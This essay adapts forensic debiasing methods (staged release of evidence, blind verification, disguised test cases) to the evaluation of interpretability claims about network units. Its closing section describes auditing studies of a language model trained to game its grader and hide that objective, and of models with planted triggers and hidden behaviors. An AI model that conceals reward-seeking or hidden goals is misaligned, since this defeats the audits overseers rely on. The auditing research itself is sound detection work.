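Dror recommends that jurors hear an audio recording before they read a transcript of it, because reading the transcript affects what they hear. A label can likewise affect what evaluators see in a blurry feature visualization. The visualization is itself an interpretation, so evaluators should see the raw data (the unit's activations and the results of experiments on the network) before they see either the visualization or its label.

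The following order is a proposal, adapted from the forensic procedures. A case manager holds the researcher's hypothesis, the label, the author's name and the hoped-for result, and releases information in stages:

| Stage | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator records before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photographs with the unit's activations, and the effect of covering parts of them | A description of what activates the unit, predictions for new photographs, and confidence in each prediction |
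| 2 | The explanation image, without a label | What the image seems to show, and every changed prediction with a reason |
| 3 | The proposed label | Whether it fits the evidence, and every changed prediction with a reason |
| After the evaluation | The author and the hoped-for result | Nothing, since the record is closed |

At the end of stage 1, the evaluator should also write down what the image ought to show if the description is right, and what would count against the description. This serves the same purpose as the DNA analyst's list of variants.

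The case manager has to make sure that the data don't reveal the claim. If the experiments cover up only the dogs' heads, the evaluator will guess that the claim is about heads. It is better to divide each photograph into a four-by-four grid and cover each square in turn. For the same reason, the tests on cat heads and headless dogs that the researcher planned in advance should wait until after stage 3.

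For stage 1, the case manager can sort the photographs into levels of activation and draw the same number at random from each, as long as the evaluator knows they were chosen this way. The case manager shouldn't use a simple random sample, because if a unit is strongly active on 2% of photographs, a sample of 60 will contain only about one of them.

### One unit, from data to label

Suppose a researcher claims that a unit detects dog heads. The case manager draws ten photographs from each of six levels of activation. The 20 photographs in the top two levels show 13 dogs, four other long-haired animals, a shaggy rug, a pair of slippers and a wool hat. Covering a square of a photograph lowers the activation most where the hair is longest, whether on the head or the body.

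The evaluator writes "long fur or shaggy texture" and predicts which of 40 new photographs will activate the unit to more than half its maximum. The case manager knows the answers but doesn't reveal them yet.

The feature visualization then shows two dark spots above something like a snout, surrounded by fur. The evaluator decides that eyes may matter and changes five predictions. After seeing the label "dog head detector", the evaluator changes seven more, mostly because the photographs show rugs or dogs facing away from the camera. Finally, the case manager scores every stage:

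| After seeing | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and covered photographs | – | – | 31 |
| The feature visualization | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| The label | 1 | 6 | 25 |

In this invented case, the label made the evaluator worse at predicting what the unit does. An accurate label should have improved the score, so not every change toward the researcher's claim is bias. Fingerprint laboratories can rarely check whether a change improved accuracy.

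But one evaluator's seven changes are weak evidence. If each change was equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in eight. All six mistakes may also come from the single idea that a photograph without a head can't activate the unit. The case manager would need more evaluators before concluding that the label caused the mistakes.

The limits from 2015 are less necessary here because the case manager keeps the original predictions and can score each stage separately, so the evaluator can make any number of changes without destroying the evidence. A 10% cap would also have allowed only four changes, which the evaluator would have used up before seeing the label. Confidence ratings are still useful. If most of the six harmful changes replaced predictions that the evaluator had marked as certain, the label probably led the evaluator to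 override clear evidence, not just to settle doubtful cases.

### Starting with the image

The best item to show first isn't always obvious. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case. Nineteen would read the interview transcript, then watch the video, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would start with the video and then read the transcript. Those who preferred to start with the video called it the most accurate record, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

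Top-activating photographs are real data, but they can also bias evaluators. Someone who sees only the top five may form a theory that the next 50 would contradict, which is a reason to show these photographs in stage 1 only as part of a sample that includes weaker activations.

For feature visualizations and saliency maps, the best order depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To test whether people learn anything about a unit from an image, the evaluator has to show them the image before the data. Someone who can already predict 31 of 40 responses from the data has little left to learn from the image, so showing the data first would make even a good image look useless. This is why the studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues had to start with images.

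A researcher doing exploratory work may also want to look at the image first. A few of the legal psychologists would have read the suspect's statement first because it could suggest alternative explanations. Similarly, an odd feature visualization can suggest an idea that nobody would have got from a list of activations. The researcher can then test the idea on new photographs.

When evaluators are judging a specific claim, it seems safer to show them the data first. Someone who has just seen a snout in an image is likely to notice the 13 dogs in the sample and explain away the rug. Otgaar and colleagues describe a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict before their final one, and the two tended to match. If early judgments persist like this, it makes sense to base them on the most reliable evidence. But an evaluator who misreads the activations may also cling to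 that mistake, so the stage 1 record should include at least one alternative description.

When there are enough evaluators, the case manager can randomly assign half of them to each order. Everyone ends up with the same information, so a consistent difference between the groups' final judgments would show how much the order matters.

### Marking predictions as right or wrong

Some evaluation tools show evaluators information they don't need. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), AI models classified photographs and explained their answers in words. An AI judge rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, and three researchers rated 192 of them to check the judge. The researchers' screens highlighted the model's answer in green if it was correct and in red if it was wrong.

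These ratings should not have depended on whether the answer was correct. The AI judge's instructions were to evaluate only the explanation, and it didn't receive the correct answer. On the forensic worksheet, the color would score low for subjectivity, because an answer is either right or wrong, but high for irrelevance. Irrelevant information can bias people even when it is objective.

The colors are most likely to have affected ratings that leave room for interpretation. One of the nine qualities was whether an explanation picked out features that distinguish the chosen class from the others. If a model mistakes one breed of dog for another because of its pointed ears, a rater who sees the color red may decide that pointed ears aren't distinctive. Red could also make raters suspect a flaw in the logic or look harder for features that aren't in the photograph. Judging whether an explanation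 was concise or followed the required format leaves less room for bias.

Red highlights must have been fairly common, because at least 50 of the 192 answers in the sample were wrong. The models were wrong only about 7% of the time overall, but the researchers deliberately included wrong answers wherever they could. Stewart and Kukucka found that random software scores changed how similar two faces looked to people, which suggests that a color could influence ratings too, though nobody knows whether it did here.

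It is also unclear how any such bias would have affected the study. The study mainly found that the models classified photographs less accurately when they had to give more formal explanations. It also found that explanations with more distinctive features tended to accompany correct answers. Neither finding relies on the researchers' ratings, so the colors can't have produced them. But the colors could have distorted the check on the AI judge, whose ratings of distinctiveness correlated with the researchers' at 0.656. If the judge recognized wrong answers by itself and rated their explanations lower, the colors would have pushed the researchers in the same direction and made the judge seem more reliable than it was. If the judge ignored correctness as instructed, the colors would have made it seem less reliable.

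Researchers can easily keep knowledge of the model's correctness from influencing ratings by showing its answer in a neutral color and revealing whether it was correct only after saving the ratings. To measure the effect of colors that mark answers as correct or incorrect, they could show those colors to half the raters.

### Objections to withholding information

Context can be essential to an evaluation. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor*, give the example of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck for about nine minutes. The pathologist declined to watch the widely seen video before performing the autopsy, saying this would avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a crucial starting point for an autopsy, and that nobody should hide them at any stage.

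Interpretability evaluators need some context too. A unit that seems to respond to dogs may actually respond to a photographer's watermark that appears on many dog photographs, and someone who knows the dataset will think of this sooner. The case manager can share facts about the dataset, the layer and the measurement from the start, because these don't reveal which answer the researcher wants. Facts that give useful context but also reveal the wanted answer are harder to handle, such as a previous paper's finding that the same layer contains dog detectors.

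Gebharter (2026) describes the underlying conflict, which forensic researchers call the criminalist's paradox. An expert who uses more background information may reach more reliable conclusions, but those conclusions are less useful to a court that wants independent evidence. The staged record helps because readers can treat the first predictions as independent evidence and the final judgment as the evaluator's best overall opinion.

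Freeman and Strömmer also suggest imagining the same case with different people in it, to see which details affect the conclusion. An evaluator of the dog head claim could ask, "Would I have accepted this evidence if the label had said 'fur detector'?" People may not know how they would have reacted, so it is more reliable to give a second evaluator the same evidence with the other label.

The staff and time needed for staged evaluation are a practical obstacle. If each evaluation takes 20 minutes, three evaluators need 30 hours in total to assess 30 units, and the case manager needs additional time to prepare the material. A small team can save some of this time by writing a program that samples the photographs, releases each stage and locks the earlier answers. Two researchers can also act as case manager for each other. A researcher working alone can't hide the hypothesis from themselves,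 but can still record predictions from the activations before generating any images.

Evaluators in a small field may also recognize the work, because they know who studies a particular network or can identify a method from the texture of its images. Krane and colleagues had a related worry, that case managers might accidentally reveal information to analysts, and suggested an organizational barrier between the two groups. Removing names and using outside evaluators should help. Evaluators can also guess the author and the hoped-for result before closing the record. If many guess correctly, the procedure didn't hide that information well enough.

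### Whether sequencing works

Jeffrey Wells, a biologist at West Virginia University, raised a more basic objection to the 2008 proposal. He agreed that a suspect's profile shouldn't influence how an analyst reads a DNA sample. But he argued that nobody knew how often it did, so laboratories that adopted the procedure couldn't tell whether it had helped.

Krane and colleagues agreed that research was necessary, but thought it would be foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to a bias seen in so many other settings. Scientists in most fields use blind procedures when they interpret data subjectively, without waiting for proof of bias in their own laboratory. This reply is a good reason to take an easy precaution, but it doesn't show whether this particular precaution works.

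A later trial, *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), gave a discouraging result. In it, 308 people assessed the risk that a fictional rapist would reoffend. Nearly all of them had no professional experience of such work. They first scored him on a standard scale, which put his risk below average, and then said how closely their own assessment would follow the scale's result. One group saw only the information needed for the scale. A second also saw irrelevant information from the start, and a third saw it after completing the scale but before giving the final assessment.

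The irrelevant information biased people's assessments, and showing it later didn't reduce the bias. The results were about 23 times as likely if the irrelevant information had an effect as if it had none, and about six times as likely if the delay made no difference as if it reduced the bias. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride thought this was too pessimistic. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) summarize their criticisms and reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*. One criticism is that laboratories following the expanded procedure are supposed to exclude irrelevant information entirely, so a trial that only delays it tests a different procedure. Oberlader and Verschuere answer that psychologists assessing offenders have little guidance about what is relevant and often use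 irrelevant information.

Another criticism is that participants learned the correct score after completing the scale, which real experts don't. The researchers revealed it so that everyone would start from the same score, so the trial couldn't show whether people score a case more accurately before they see biasing information. That is a large part of what sequential unmasking is for. The trial also didn't test limiting or logging changes, although participants had to justify their final assessment.

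The result still raises a concern about the proposed order, because evaluators see the label before their final judgment. The label may sway them as much as if they had seen it at the start, and writing down a reason for each change may not prevent this. The concern does not apply to the author's name and the hoped-for result, which stay hidden throughout. A researcher who uses the procedure should therefore report the stage 1 predictions as the main result, because nothing the evaluator sees later can affect them.

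Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had taken steps to limit their own exposure to biasing information. If readers of a paper are told only that its evaluators followed sequential unmasking, they may likewise trust the final judgments more than the evidence justifies.

None of the interpretability studies described so far compared different orders for the data, the image and the label, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial. A trial could follow the same design, with one group that never sees the label, one that sees it first and one that sees it last. The researchers would use units whose behavior they had already measured and make some of the labels false. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40% in how often people accept a false label, they would need about 97 people in each group if each person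 judged one unit. They could use fewer people if each judged many units, provided the analysis accounted for some people being easier to persuade than others.

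## Having a second evaluator check the claim blind

An evaluator who sees the evidence in a sensible order can still misread it, so it helps to have a second person check the claim. How much it helps depends on what that person already knows.

An ordinary reviewer checks the reasoning in the finished work, usually without repeating the evaluation, whereas a verifier repeats it and reaches their own conclusion. Verification is blind if the verifier doesn't know the first evaluator's conclusion, and non-blind otherwise.

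A reviewer has to see the conclusion to catch a missing control or a claim that goes beyond the evidence. But reviewers also respond to things that shouldn't matter. *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see the authors' names were more likely than blind reviewers to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

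Few crime laboratories verify every decision blind. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) reports answers from 49 firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets to judge whether the same gun fired them. 12% said their laboratory always required blind verification, and 27% said it always required non-blind verification. The other 61% worked in laboratories that required verification for only some decisions.

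In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022) asked 79 examiners how often a verifier disagreed with them. Most (72.4%) said "rarely", and another 22.4% said "never". The examiners may nearly always be right, or verifiers may tend to go along with them.

### What changes when the verifier doesn't know the first conclusion

Mattijssen, Witteman, Berger and Stoel (2020) compared blind and non-blind verification in real European firearms cases. The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services' *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a short summary for lawyers, reports that examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence for 42.3% of proposed conclusions when the second examiner was blind, and for 12.5% when the second examiner wasn't. The odds of disagreement were therefore about five times higher with blind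 verification.

Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call this the only empirical study of verification in firearms examination. They also point out its main limit, that nobody knew the true answers. Blind verifiers may have caught more errors, but some of the extra disagreements may have been their own mistakes. The examiners also disagreed about a matter of degree, so 42.3% doesn't mean that nearly half reached opposite conclusions.

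Even so, many of the non-blind verifiers would probably have answered differently if they hadn't seen the first conclusion. Scurich and Albright consider non-blind verification worse than useless when it gives the impression that two people reached a conclusion independently. In one proficiency test they cite, an examiner wrongly matched a bullet, and the verifier, who knew the examiner's conclusion, agreed without discussion.

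Accounts of the study differ on the role of status. According to Scurich and Albright, knowing the first conclusion had a larger effect when the first examiner had higher status, such as permission to testify in court. The North Carolina summary instead reports that higher-status examiners had about 2.5 times the odds of having their proposed conclusion become the final one. The study's lead author gives a similar account in a later review (Mattijssen, Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2023, in *Interpol review of forensic firearm examination 2019–2022*), in which status affects the outcome of the discussion between the two examiners. Both effects could be real, but the effect on discussion has better support.

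A verifier who knows the first conclusion isn't always biased toward it. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave fingerprint specialists six comparisons each. A control group of 15 saw only the prints. Another 12 also saw conclusions supposedly from a competent examiner, and 16 saw conclusions supposedly from an internationally recognized expert's real case.

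The specialists who saw someone else's conclusions became more reluctant to declare a match. They gave fewer definite answers than the control group and made fewer errors. In a similar experiment with 86 medical students, however, the supplied conclusions tended to lead people into mistakes, especially when the conclusions were wrong. The specialists in the two biased groups made four errors in 168 comparisons, or about 2%, while the students made 46 errors, in at least 9% of their comparisons.

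The specialists may have suspected a trick, which a verifier has less reason to do in routine work. Or their expertise may have protected them from error, though expertise may not protect interpretability researchers in the same way.

### What an independent second look catches

To test whether a second examiner catches mistakes, researchers need fingerprints whose source they know. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) used such prints from an earlier test, in which 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs each. Seven months later, they gave 72 of those examiners 25 of the same pairs without telling them the pairs were repeats. They could then compare a second look by the same person with an independent look by someone else.

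The examiners had missed 8.8% of true matches by saying that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. The last column of the table shows how many of these mistakes would remain if someone checked every conclusion that the fingers were different.

| Who looks again | Missed matches disputed | Missed matches corroborated | True matches still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same examiner, months later | 70% | 30% | 2.7% |
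| Another examiner, blind | 81% | 19% | 1.7% |

The second examiner has an advantage partly because examiners differ in skill. Some miss far more matches than others, so a colleague picked at random is likely to do better than the person who made the mistake.

An examiner can reject a mistaken conclusion without reaching the correct one. When the original examiners looked again at 226 of their missed matches, they repeated the mistake in 68 and correctly declared a match in only 47. In the other 111, they decided that the prints didn't support a conclusion either way.

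False matches were much rarer. Five examiners made six of them in the first test. Other examiners compared the same six pairs 143 times without making a false match. They correctly said that the prints came from different fingers 116 times and were unsure 27 times. Four of the five examiners who made a false match saw the pair again, and none repeated the mistake.

This is encouraging, but six pairs can't rule out a minority of false matches that would fool almost everyone. Even if 39% of false matches were like that, a sample of six would contain none about 5% of the time. The bullet study had a similar result, with no false match repeated. But on average only 2.3 people saw each set of bullets, so there were few chances to repeat one.

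In the fingerprint study, Ulery and colleagues estimated the effect of blind verification from how often examiners independently agreed, without having anyone verify a colleague's work. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* adds that examiners in such studies know they are being tested, and that the prints tend to be clearer than those from crime scenes.

### How many false claims survive

Suppose six false claims about units have passed a first evaluator. If a blind second evaluator catches 70% of such claims, 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 of them will go undetected on average.

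Suppose the second evaluator knows that the first one accepted the claims, and that this cuts the odds of disagreeing fivefold, as in the firearms study. The odds fall from 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, to about 0.47, which is a probability of 0.47/1.47, or about 32%. About 4.1 false claims then survive. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, since it comes from disagreements about all conclusions, right or wrong.

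So far, each false claim has had the same chance of getting caught. Suppose instead that four of the six come with images that would fool anyone, such as heatmaps from a program that traces edges. The blind evaluator misses those four and catches 70% of the other two, which leaves an average of 4 + 2 × 0.3 = 4.6 false claims undetected.

| Second evaluator | No image fools everyone | Four images fool everyone |
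|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1.8 survive | 4.6 survive |
| Knows the first conclusion | 4.1 survive | 5.4 survive |

With four images that fool everyone, blindness prevents less than one extra mistake. These images also make agreement between evaluators much less informative. Suppose the first evaluator also accepted 24 true claims, so that 80% of the accepted claims are true, and the blind evaluator agrees with 90% of the true ones. If no image fools everyone, 92% of the claims that both evaluators accept are true. If four images do, the figure is 82%, only slightly above the original 80%, even though it would still be accurate to report that two people had independently agreed.

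### Giving the second evaluator different evidence

Blind verification keeps the second evaluator from deferring to a colleague, but an image that both people see can still bias them both. In a 2024 case in Rhode Island, three examiners matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun. Scurich wrote in Scientific American that they had concentrated on a few marks that lined up and overlooked a plain difference, rounded corners on one cartridge case and square corners on the other. He said non-blind verification made the problem worse. Blind verification might well have helped, but a blind examiner would also have been tempted to focus on the matching marks.

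An interpretability team can reduce this problem by giving the second evaluator new evidence. If the first evaluator decided from a feature visualization that a unit detects dog heads, the second shouldn't see that visualization. They could instead see how strongly the unit activates on a fresh sample of photographs, and how the activation changes when parts of each photograph are covered. The second evaluator then describes what the unit detects without knowing the first description, and a third person compares the two.

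A second method is a useful check only if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM both failed the tests on random networks, so a heatmap from one does little to confirm a heatmap from the other. Covering parts of the photograph is a better check on either, because it doesn't share their tendency to trace edges.

The second method doesn't have to be very good. In the example with four irresistible images, suppose the new evidence gives the second evaluator a 25% chance of catching each false claim, whichever image came with it. That leaves 4.5 false claims on average, slightly fewer than the 4.6 left by a much sharper evaluator who looks at the original images.

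The drawback is that disagreements become harder to interpret, because one evaluator may have made a mistake or the two kinds of evidence may support different conclusions. A team with enough people can give the original image to one verifier and new evidence to another. If the two people who saw the image agree with each other but not with the third, the image may be misleading. If they disagree with each other, the image is probably ambiguous, or one of them misread it.

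### Choosing which claims to verify

The Bullet Black Box Working Group recommends verifying every comparison decision. A team that has labeled thousands of units can't do this, but it can verify every claim its main conclusion depends on, the claims the first evaluator found difficult, and a random sample of the rest.

Difficulty is a useful but imperfect guide. In the fingerprint study, other examiners reached the same conclusion for 85% of the matches the first examiner rated easy or medium, but for only 55% of those rated difficult. However, the ratings didn't predict well which missed matches an examiner would repeat. Examiners also sometimes disagreed about easy comparisons, so the random sample should include claims that seemed obvious.

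The team should also verify claims that the first evaluator rejected. Fingerprint laboratories routinely verify matches, but only some verify other conclusions. Yet the examiners in the study missed true matches far more often than they declared false ones. Scurich and colleagues cite data from Houston's crime laboratory on fingerprint examiners who consulted a colleague. The most common change after a consultation was from "different fingers" to "match", for 22 prints. No conclusion changed from "match" to "different fingers". Consultation isn't blind verification, but the pattern suggests that a laboratory that checks only its matches will overlook many mistakes. In interpretability, those mistakes could include rejecting faithful heatmaps that look odd.

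Another reason to include rejected claims is that if verifiers receive only claims a colleague has accepted, they know the first conclusion without being told. The case manager can mix accepted and rejected claims and keep the proportions secret.

The choice of verifier also matters. In the bullet study, two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false matches, and three made nearly half of the false exclusions. It is better to assign verifiers at random from a larger group, because if the same two evaluators always check each other, a weak one may go unnoticed for a long time. But a low error rate isn't enough to identify a good verifier. Most examiners who made no errors also gave fewer correct answers than average, because they called the evidence inconclusive more often.

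### Resolving disagreements

Both evaluators should record their conclusions, confidence and reasons before they learn what the other thinks. Otherwise, they might settle a disagreement in conversation and leave no record of it. Status might also affect whose conclusion they adopt. If a junior examiner's proposed conclusion had an even chance of becoming the final one, a senior examiner's, with 2.5 times the odds, would have a 71% chance. Seniority doesn't always have this effect. In Houston, it wasn't associated with whether an examiner's decision changed after a consultation.

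The written reasons also help people review errors later. Members of the Bullet Black Box Working Group reviewed the comparisons that had produced the most errors. In many cases they couldn't tell how the examiner had reached the decision, because the study hadn't required notes.

The working group distinguishes contradictory conclusions from disagreements about whether there is enough evidence. If one examiner says two bullets came from the same gun and another says they didn't, one of them is wrong. If one says "same gun" and the other says "inconclusive", they may see the same similarities and differ only in how much evidence they require. In the bullet study, nearly all disagreements were about whether there was enough evidence, and examiners contradicted each other less than 1% of the time.

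Two evaluators who describe a unit differently may disagree about what activates it, or they may be using different words for the same thing. Suppose one writes "dog heads" and the other "long fur". The case manager can ask each of them to predict which new photographs will activate the unit, then pick 20 photographs on which their predictions differ. Each prediction is either "active" or "not active", so exactly one evaluator will be right about each photograph. If the "long fur" evaluator is right about 16 of the 20, "long fur" is clearly the better description, because a result at least that good would occur only about 0.6% of the time by chance. If the score is 11 to 9, the unit may respond to something neither evaluator has thought of. If the case manager can't find any photographs on which their predictions differ, the disagreement was probably about wording.

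When one evaluator accepts a claim and the other can't tell, the team can collect more evidence or state the claim more cautiously. It shouldn't automatically reject every disputed claim. In the example where no image fools everyone, the blind evaluator disputes 4.2 false claims on average, but also 2.4 true ones, so more than a third of the disputed claims are true.

Some disagreements will remain because no practical experiment can settle them. A third evaluator can examine the evidence without knowing either conclusion or who reached it. But if the third evaluator sees the same image, a two-to-one vote may only mean the image fools most people. The team should therefore publish the original disagreements as well as the final conclusions. For example, it could report that the evaluators disagreed about nine of 40 claims, that experiments settled six of those, and that three are still open.

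## Measuring evaluators' error rates with hidden test cases

A team can follow every safeguard described so far and still not know how often its evaluators are wrong. To measure the error rate, someone has to give the evaluators claims already known to be true or false and count their mistakes. Their rate of agreement can't replace this test, because the same image may mislead them all.

Decoys in an announced test partly measure evaluators' error rates, but people may work differently when they know someone is checking. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study that sent laboratories some samples as announced tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories made more false positive and more false negative errors on the disguised samples.

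### Houston's hidden firearms cases

Since December 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, has slipped disguised test cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. A separate quality division runs the program. Staff fire bullets from guns that the police are about to destroy, for example, and mark the bullets with ultraviolet ink to track which gun fired each one. They invent a suspect and an offense, then submit the evidence through the police property room in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. Since mid-2018 the target has been one case a month, about 5% of the firearms section's work.

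Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 cases completed by June 2021, which produced 570 determinations. Twelve involved bullets whose source the laboratory could no longer establish, and 29 involved items too poor to compare. That leaves 529:

| True answer | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns | 37 | 106 | 0 |

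The examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions. But in the 143 comparisons where the guns were different, they gave a definite answer only 37 times. Much of this caution may have been justified, because the laboratory deliberately sent difficult material, and it accepts "inconclusive" as a satisfactory result. Still, examiners who always answered "inconclusive" would also have made no errors. Two examiners reached each result jointly, so the figures measure the laboratory's procedure and provide little information about any one examiner.

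Examiners sometimes recognize test cases. By the end of 2018, they had spotted three of the 25 completed in the firearms section, and analysts in all sections had spotted 51 of 901. One firearms examiner recognized a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another thought the evidence looked "too clean". One said a gun smelled familiar and guessed correctly, although she had never handled it. In other sections, one clue was handwriting on forms that looked too neat to be a police officer's. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who correctly reports a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess, which helps it find and remove such clues.

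Interpretability tests can leak in similar ways. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, then had an AI model look for them. Before the first audit, they found that error messages from the auditor's software would have exposed the layer that added the flaw, and they fixed this.

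### How scoring changed the result of a bullet test

Most firearms examiners take announced proficiency tests from a commercial provider, and reported error rates are usually 1% or less. One such test in 2023 had a much worse result. Examiners received a bullet from a known gun and had to say whether four other bullets came from the same gun. None of them did. One came from a different type of gun, so it was easy to exclude, and 98% of examiners did so. The other three came from a single gun that left more similar marks.

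Scurich and Albright give the number of answers for each bullet. Across the three hard ones, examiners gave 840 answers: 161 false matches, 272 correct exclusions and 407 "inconclusive". The error rate depends on which answers we count:

| Scoring rule | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four bullets, "inconclusive" counts as correct | 162 of 1,119 | 14.5% |
| Hard bullets, "inconclusive" counts as correct | 161 of 840 | 19.2% |
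| Hard bullets, definite answers only | 161 of 433 | 37.2% |
| Hard bullets, "inconclusive" counts as wrong | 568 of 840 | 67.6% |

Scurich and Albright write that leaving out the inconclusive answers would raise the rate to as high as 35%. Their own counts give slightly more:

$$\frac{161}{161 + 272} = \frac{161}{433} \approx 0.372$$

The 19% figure estimates how often examiners wrongly declare a match when given bullets like these, while the 37% figure estimates how often they are wrong when they give a definite answer about them. Both are legitimate measures, so a report should publish the counts so that readers can calculate either.

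The provider accepted "inconclusive" because it was the most common answer, an approach called consensus scoring. This is reasonable if the bullets don't carry enough information for a decision. But if most evaluators share a bias, consensus scoring counts the biased answer as correct. An interpretability team that scored claims by majority vote would mark an evaluator wrong for rejecting an image that fools most of the others.

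The examiners' expectations also mattered. A committee of their professional association asked some of the examiners who had made errors about them. Some had assumed that there had to be a match. One believed that their laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers and chose the nearest definite one. The test kits also varied. One laboratory bought two, and a committee member judged that only one kit's bullets were marked well enough for a definite conclusion.

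The 840 answers are also weaker evidence than 840 independent answers would be. About 22% of examiners made at least one false match, but about 47% would have if mistakes on the three hard bullets had been independent. All three bullets came from the same barrel, so an examiner who matched one to the known gun would naturally match the other two.

An FBI study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), had a very different result. Volunteer examiners made 2,842 usable comparisons of bullets from different guns and declared only 20 false matches, or 0.7%. Counting only definite answers, the rate was 2.0%. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 mistakes. The volunteers knew they were in a study, but about a third of their comparisons were true matches, so an examiner who expected to find some wasn't misled. The large difference between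 the two tests is another reason not to apply error rates from one setting to another.

### Planting a shortcut in an image classifier

Firearms laboratories know the right answer because they fired the bullets. Interpretability researchers can get similar certainty by planting a property in a network.

Julius Adebayo, who also led the tests on networks with random weights, did this with Muelly and other colleagues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to estimate bone maturity from X-rays of children's hands. In some training sets they added a hospital tag to every image from one age group, so the network could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. In others they added stripes or blurred the background.

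They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut. If $f(x)$ is its answer for image $x$, $s(x)$ is the same image with the tag added, and $j$ is the age group that had the tag in training, the score is

$$P\big(f(s(x)) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

or how often adding the tag changes some other answer to $j$. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every planted cue and every age group.

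The researchers compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity in which identical images score 1 and two random images score close to 0. The results for the tag were:

| Comparison | Three other gradient methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-ray, network relies on the tag: similarity to a map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged X-ray, network ignores the tag: similarity to the same map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
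| X-ray without a tag: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

An evaluator who already suspects the tag can use these heatmaps to look for signs of it. But the maps also marked the tag when the network ignored it, so they could produce false positives. Guided Backprop was the best at marking the tag when it mattered, but also the most prone to marking it when it didn't, as we might expect from a method that tends to trace edges. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

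The last row simulates an evaluator who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary X-rays. With Guided Backprop, the two networks' maps look much the same, so the evaluator sees no sign of a problem. The other maps differ more, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that those maps show no sign of one either. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But in practice, an evaluator usually has only one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

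In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged dog breed classifiers. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each for use. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut, warning |
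|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for chosen concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores leaned toward rejecting the defective network. Without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people somewhat more cautious. But the influential training images also lowered the normal network's median rating to 3, and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show small differences. An evaluator looking for an unknown problem also has no warning.

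Feature visualizations have had similar problems. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants used synthetic images to try to identify triggers planted in networks. A trigger is a pattern that makes a network give a wrong answer. No single method helped participants succeed more than half the time, and none helped with triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

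### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing exercise on a language model they had trained to seek high scores from the program that grades answers during training, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had several tools, including a sparse autoencoder, whose units helped expose the objective, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

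This shows that a blind search can succeed, but three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI investigator audit each one many times.

The 2025 exercise didn't include models with nothing to find, so it couldn't measure false alarms. These matter because an auditor could catch every suspicious model by calling all models suspicious. The scoring in *AuditBench* similarly doesn't penalize wrong guesses, because the investigator makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any is right. It is still a sensible way to compare tools.

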